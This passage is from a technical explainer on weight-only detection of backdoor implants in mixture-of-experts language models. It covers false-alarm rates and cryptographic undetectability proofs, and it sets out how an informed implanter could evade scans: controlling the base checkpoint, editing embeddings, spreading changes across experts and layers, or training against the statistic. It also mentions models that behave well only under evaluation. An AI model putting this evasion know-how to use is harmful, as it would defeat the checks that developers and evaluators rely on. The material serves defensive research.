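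Clean fine-tunes are the hardest requirement to meet. Khilar's smallest setup needs six, which are easy to make with a model that fits on one consumer graphics card. Training all of a model's weights commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes, or 15 servers with eight H200 processors each, before counting the memory for processing the text. LoRA would need much less memory, but its low-rank deltas would be a poor guide to how full fine-tuning changes a spectrum.

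Public releases provide only some of the known-clean checkpoints needed as references. Comparing R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3 shows how reinforcement learning changed each expert, but a third party's short fine-tune may change them quite differently. If DeepSeek is the suspect, its other releases cannot be assumed clean.

Researchers could produce the first real error rates by training dozens of clean and implanted versions of a small model such as OLMoE and scanning every expert. But the results might not hold for a model a hundred times larger, since Lelle's detector failed after less than a fivefold increase in size.

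### How many flags would be false

Even a fairly accurate scan produces mostly false alarms if implants are rare. Suppose a model-sharing site scans 10,000 fine-tuned models, ten of which have an implant, and the scan catches 90% of implants and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. It would flag about 500 clean models and nine with implants. Both rates are assumptions, and the 90% rate is optimistic given the results at 7 billion parameters.

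The scan flags nine of the ten implanted models and about 500 of the 9,990 clean ones. Only nine of roughly 509 flags are correct, so 98% are false. In general, if p is the share of models with an implant, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate:

share of flags that are false = (1 − p)f / (ph + (1 − p)f)

The table shows how this share changes with a hit rate of 90%.

| Models with an implant | False-alarm rate 5% | False-alarm rate 0.5% | False-alarm rate 0.05% |
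|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 33% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 85% | 35% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 85% | 36% |

If one model in 1,000 has an implant, a detector's false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09% for half its flags to be correct. Showing that a detector achieves this rate would take tests on about 3,300 clean models with no false alarms. The weight-only tests described here used between one and 150 clean models.

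False positives can also far outnumber real detections within a single model. If a scan of DeepSeek-V3 flagged both experts in a two-expert implant, it would also be expected to flag about 40 others by chance at a threshold of three standard deviations.

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. In the example, a flag raises the probability of an implant from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 57. A flag from another test with the same error rates would raise it to about 1 in 4, but only if the two tests' false alarms were independent. Those of two statistics from the same delta would not be, so a behavioural test is a better second test, although it takes more work than scanning the weights.

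A clean result is also hard to interpret. In the example, it lowers the chance of an implant from 0.1% to about 0.01%. The best statistic in Lelle's larger model had a hit rate of 9 in 19. At that rate, a clean result would lower the chance only to about 0.05%.

The scan is more useful when investigators already have a reason to suspect a model. If one in ten of the models under investigation had an implant, two thirds of the flags would be correct at the same 5% false-alarm rate. An investigator with a short list of suspect models could also follow up every flag, which would be hard for a site with 10,000 uploads.

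## What an informed implanter could do

Most results for weight-only detectors come from implants that were not designed to evade them. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, for example, state that their perfect scores on adapters assume an attacker who does not adapt to the detector. An implanter who knows how a per-expert scan works can evade it in several ways. The easiest ways require also controlling the checkpoint that the analyst uses for comparison.

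### A publisher that controls both checkpoints

If a publisher puts an implant into a model during pretraining, the base and the instruction-tuned release both contain it, so it cancels out of the delta. The publisher doesn't need to know which statistics the analyst uses. The implant has to survive instruction tuning, but that may not be hard. When Khilar trained 17 small backdoored models for another epoch on clean data, average attack success was still 0.99.

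The analyst then has to compare experts within one checkpoint. In the earlier worked example, an implant in a single direction began to show in the delta's spectrum at about 0.05% of the matrix's norm. When the implant has to stand out from the full matrix instead, the same formula gives a threshold of about 1.6%, 33 times as high. The real threshold is higher still, because real expert matrices have strong directions of their own.

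Withholding the base has the same effect and takes no effort. The publisher also decides which file to call the base. A high cosine similarity shows that two checkpoints are related, but not that the earlier one is free of implants.

Large customers, regulators or download sites could require publishers to release the base checkpoint and several intermediate ones. If the publisher added an implant between two of these checkpoints, it would be in the difference between their weights. This would not help if the publisher added the implant before the earliest released checkpoint. It also would not help if the model learned the implant gradually from the pretraining data, because the implant's trace would grow along with everything else the model learned.

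Someone would also have to verify that training led from each checkpoint to the next. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) discuss how a developer could prove that it ran a training algorithm correctly. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because some of their backdoors require tampering only with those numbers. The approach suits a customer who hands a standard algorithm to a computing provider, but it is much harder to apply when the customer relies on the developer's expertise, as anyone who downloads a language model does.

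Comparing many releases is of limited help, because every fine-tune of an implanted base inherits the implant, whoever made the fine-tune. Models that the publisher trained from scratch might not contain it, but experts do not correspond between these models, so the analyst cannot subtract their weights.

### Changes outside the experts

A third party who starts from a public model cannot alter the publisher's copy of the base, but can leave the experts unchanged, as in the Jane Street models and the load-hijack attack, where every expert's delta was zero. The implant could also go in the token embeddings. Khilar cites the TrojFM attack, which changed only the embedding rows of the trigger's tokens in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and succeeded 93.5–98.3% of the time.

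The implanter gives up little by avoiding the experts, but an analyst who compares the whole file with the original can still find the change. In the TrojFM case, only a handful of embedding rows would differ. Detection is harder when the publisher is the suspect and instruction tuning has changed every row. It is hardest for parts with no siblings to compare against, such as the shared expert.

### Changes spread thinly over many experts

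An implanter could also divide the change among many experts so that none of them stands out. Within one layer, the number of experts that process each token limits how far this can go. DeepSeek-V3 adds together the outputs of eight routed experts for each token. Suppose an implant works if one of them has a change of size 0.3F in a single direction, where F is the norm of the ordinary tuning delta. If all eight split the change equally, each needs a change of about 0.038F. Altering more experts in that layer does not reduce the shares further, because only eight of them act on the token.

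One layer therefore allows at most about an eightfold reduction. But the outputs of successive layers also add up, so two layers allow a 16-fold reduction and three allow 24-fold. The table compares these shares with the worked example's detection threshold of 0.016F. Ordinary noise produces singular values of up to 0.034F.

| Experts that share the change | Change in each | Largest singular value |
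|---|---|---|
| One | 0.3F | 0.301F |
| Eight in one layer | 0.038F | 0.046F |
| Eight in each of two layers | 0.019F | 0.034F |
| Eight in each of three layers | 0.013F | No separate peak |

The implant still produces a peak 35% above the noise when it is spread among eight experts in one layer. When it is spread across two layers, the peak is only 1% above the noise, and with three layers it disappears. Changes totaling about 7.5F could stay below the threshold if they were spread over all 58 mixture-of-experts layers.

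This idealised estimate assumes that the eight experts have equal routing weights, that their effects add up, and that all layers are equally useful. The last assumption may not hold. Khilar cites a test of the BadEdit attack on GPT2-XL, a dense model, in which implants were weakest when confined to the first ten or last five layers. The router may also choose different experts when the context changes, so the implanter might have to alter more than eight to ensure that eight always act on the trigger. But a trigger of several tokens can reach several sets of experts, and attention can combine their effects, which would allow smaller shares than the table shows.

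A third party who spreads an implant across the experts can no longer leave most of the file identical to the original. This is a small disadvantage, because a benign full fine-tune also changes every expert, and BadMoE worked about as well when spread over all the experts.

The analyst can respond by adding the shares back together, since their sum must noticeably affect the triggered token for the implant to work. For each candidate token, the analyst can take the vector that reaches a layer in the trusted base, pass it through the old and new versions of the experts that the router selects, and compare the combined outputs. If ordinary changes in different experts are independent, dividing an implant among K experts makes it K times weaker relative to the noise in each expert, but only √K times weaker in the sum. With 24 experts, that is about 5 times instead of 24. The gain from summing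 would probably be smaller in practice, because ordinary tuning also changes experts in common directions, for example when they learn the chat format. Nobody seems to have tried this on an implant, and it requires running small parts of the suspect model.

Comparing releases also helps the analyst if someone puts the same implant into several fine-tunes of one base. Averaging their deltas preserves the common part and shrinks independent changes, so with nine models the threshold would fall from 0.016F to about 0.005F. An implanter can avoid this by using each implant only once.

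### Changes shaped to look ordinary

An implanter who knows which statistic the analyst computes can try to keep it within the normal range. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes earlier work on a face-recognition network in which the attackers considered tests based on the rank and singular values of the altered weights, then found ways to bypass them.

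Khilar ran the most relevant experiments, again on small dense language models. He tested his trigger-reading method, which scans only the early layers, against simulated attackers who knew progressively more about it.

| What the attacker does | Triggers recovered | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 | Near 1.00 |
| Leaves some of the scanned layers unchanged | 12 of 14 | Near 1.00 |
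| Also disguises those layers | 10 of 12 | Near 1.00 |
| Avoids all the scanned layers and disguises them | 0 of 16 | 1.00 or 0.77, depending on the disguise |
| Trains the model to keep the statistic low | 0 of 2 | 1.00 |

When the backdoor avoided all the scanned layers, one kind of disguise destroyed it in four of eight models, which explains the average of 0.77, while the other left it working in all eight. Training against the statistic had no measurable drawback. Clean accuracy stayed at 0.88, the same as without the evasion, and the result was 0 of 2 at each of the four strengths that Khilar tried. This is a small experiment, with two triggers and one training run for each combination, but it is the strongest evidence that knowing the statistic is enough to defeat it.

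The rules that were easiest to defeat used the suspect model's own weight changes to choose which layers to read. One rule read the earliest layers with any change, and recovered 0 of 10 triggers once the attacker had disguised the untouched layers. Another ignored layers whose changes were small compared with those in clean models, and recovered 0 of 8 against a different disguise. It also failed on an undisguised model trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, because no layer passed the test. A third rule, which compared each layer with the rest of the same model, still recovered 4 of 4, but Khilar expects a longer version of the same disguise to defeat it.

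An implanter who knows that the analyst chooses which experts to investigate by the size of their deltas could also make the altered experts look average, or make harmless ones look suspicious. The analyst can avoid relying on size by measuring every expert's response to every token. For the gate and up projections in DeepSeek-V3, this takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations, 33 times as many as finding all the singular values. A desktop computer that sustains 10¹² operations per second would need 31 hours, once the trusted base has supplied the token vectors.

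But scanning more places does not help if the analyst keeps only the highest score. In one of Khilar's models, scanning three of the deeper layers revealed the trigger, while scanning a much wider range missed it because noisier layers produced higher scores. In the models trained against his statistic, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the parts he examined, but the combined ranking missed it. Reporting the top candidate from each part would have found it every time, though Khilar did not measure how many false leads this would produce in clean models. One candidate for each routed expert in DeepSeek-V3 would make a list of up to 14,848 tokens. Testing each on 150 prompts, as Hughes and colleagues did in their trigger search, would take up to 2.2 million prompts.

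#### Keeping the statistics secret or changing them

An implanter cannot revise copies of a model that people have already downloaded, which gives the analyst one lasting advantage. Anyone can later devise a new statistic and apply it to the old files. The implanter would have to make the weights look ordinary under tests that did not yet exist, whereas Khilar's attacker had to pass only one known test.

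Using several statistics helps catch less careful implants. Tanveer's Phi-2 implant altered two tensors. His spectral check flagged only one of them, but the comparison with the original model also revealed a large outlier. An evaluator could also choose some statistics at random after each release, or keep them secret.

If the test is secret, other evaluators cannot repeat it, the publisher cannot contest its result, and the protection ends when someone leaks the method. Choosing tests at random avoids most of these problems, because the evaluator can publish the full list of possible tests in advance. But each new statistic needs its own clean null and adds another chance of a false alarm. An implant that looks ordinary under every statistic on the list will pass whichever ones the evaluator picks.

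### Proofs that some implants cannot be detected

Researchers have used ideas from cryptography to prove that, for certain networks, no practical test of the weights can reliably find an implant. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell an implanted model from a clean one, even with access to all the weights. It is statistically undetectable if implanted and clean models have nearly the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would not help.

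Goldwasser and colleagues proved computational undetectability for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. In both, the hidden layer's weights are random numbers, and the attacker tampers only with how they are drawn. The attacker can then change the classification of any input by altering the input slightly. One proof depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The other depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which here means detecting that noisy data vary a little more along one hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. Sparse PCA resembles the search for a single-direction implant in a noisy delta when the implant is too weak to produce a peak.

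The lattice-based version needs no special equipment. Collins and Cumberland (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built it with two standard scientific software packages and found no detectable difference between clean and backdoored models in weights or behaviour. However, Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the backdoor is of limited use, because someone without the secret can efficiently find input changes that work even better.

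Their own construction is statistically undetectable and covers deep networks, but only under strict conditions. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input and never changes during training. The later layers must be close to invertible, so that they never map clearly different vectors to nearly the same output, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The secret is a change to the input that the first layer reduces to almost nothing, so the original and changed inputs give almost the same output. In a test with 100 inputs, this change produced an output at least a hundred million times smaller than that of any change found by three search algorithms.

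The guarantee is stronger when the first layer compresses its input more. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the distance between the clean and backdoored distributions is at most √(m/n), where the layer has n inputs and m outputs. In the researchers' image demonstration, with 784 inputs and 256 outputs, the bound is 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. A bound this loose guarantees little, although ordinary tests might still miss the backdoor.

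Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, work with models closer to those people use. They start from pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers, and alter only the final fully connected layers. Their proof depends on sparse PCA. In nine tests, average attack success ranged from 61% to 99.6%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.2 to 9.1 percentage points. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also adapts the cryptographic approach to modern classifiers and reports high attack success against every defence it tested, but these results are experimental.

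| Proof | Type of network | Unproved assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random Fourier features, one hidden layer | A lattice problem is hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random ReLU network, one hidden layer | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Fully connected layers of pretrained image classifiers | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep network with a fixed random first layer | None |

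For Bogdanov and colleagues, the lattice assumption matters only for showing that outsiders cannot find the secret.

None of these proofs covers a trained mixture-of-experts language model. Its embeddings and experts change during training, and the gate and up projections in DeepSeek-V3 compress 7,168 numbers to 2,048, which breaks the condition that later layers be nearly invertible. Choudhary and colleagues' proof also compares the backdoored model with a clean copy with added random noise, not with the original file. An analyst who has the original would see the noise, and it would look unusual for fine-tuning, because Altaf found that real weight updates are concentrated in fewer directions than noise is. The result is therefore more worrying when the analyst has no trusted original for comparison.

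Other constructions do apply to language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe one that uses obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. It is far too inefficient for practical use, and even the clean models in its proof have to contain scrambled circuits. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes another that writes cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. It is designed to stop anyone from finding an input that sets off the backdoor, not to make the altered weights look normal, so a scan might flag such a model even though nobody could find the trigger.

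If the proofs' assumptions hold, no weight test can certify every kind of network as clean. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore recommend looking for defences that work without detecting backdoors, such as adding random noise to each input before the model processes it. This can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker can alter an input, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can plan for it. Further training is also unreliable. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models on a small clean dataset, which cut attack success from 61% to 22% in one case but left it at 99% or more in two others.

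### Implants that a model has to learn

In all the cryptographic constructions, the attacker directly chooses the weights or the random numbers used to produce them. Many language-model implants instead come from training on poisoned examples, and Kaneko argues that such implants cannot have the same protection.

Suppose the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger affects training only through the labels of the examples, which show the model where to produce the payload. If the model applies the rule to new inputs, the training procedure has learned it from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same procedure. Making the rule too hard to learn would keep it secret, but would also prevent the attacker's own model from learning it.

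Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers. In one version, the rule depended on the number at a single secret position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models applied the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders' models reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule mixed all 16 numbers using a secret key, and both sets of models stayed at about 50%, the level of chance. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

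Kaneko's result is encouraging, but it is about reconstructing the trigger rule, which he distinguishes from detecting a backdoor, so it doesn't show that a scan will find an implant. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, and an outside evaluator usually has none. It doesn't apply to an implanter who edits the weights directly.

A defender can get some of the missing examples by running the model. Kaneko used an existing trigger-search method to propose inputs and labelled each one by whether the backdoored model produced the payload. When the trigger was one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight strings the defender generally needed more, and with ten most attempts failed. An implanter can therefore make this approach harder by using a more complicated trigger, although the model then needs more poisoned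 examples to learn it.

Pairing a weight scan with behavioural tests also makes evasion harder. Khilar observes that, in published attacks, restricting which weights change to avoid detection has almost no drawback for the attacker, whereas evasions that constrain behaviour tend to reduce the model's abilities. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine checks on a model's origin with input filtering and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough.

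An informed implanter might also evade behavioural tests. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues warn that a malicious adapter might behave well when the model recognises an evaluation and misbehave only in real use. Nobody seems to have measured how hard it would be for an implanter to evade a per-expert scan and a behavioural test at the same time. A publisher might not have to evade either if the implant was already in the base model and no tester tries the trigger.
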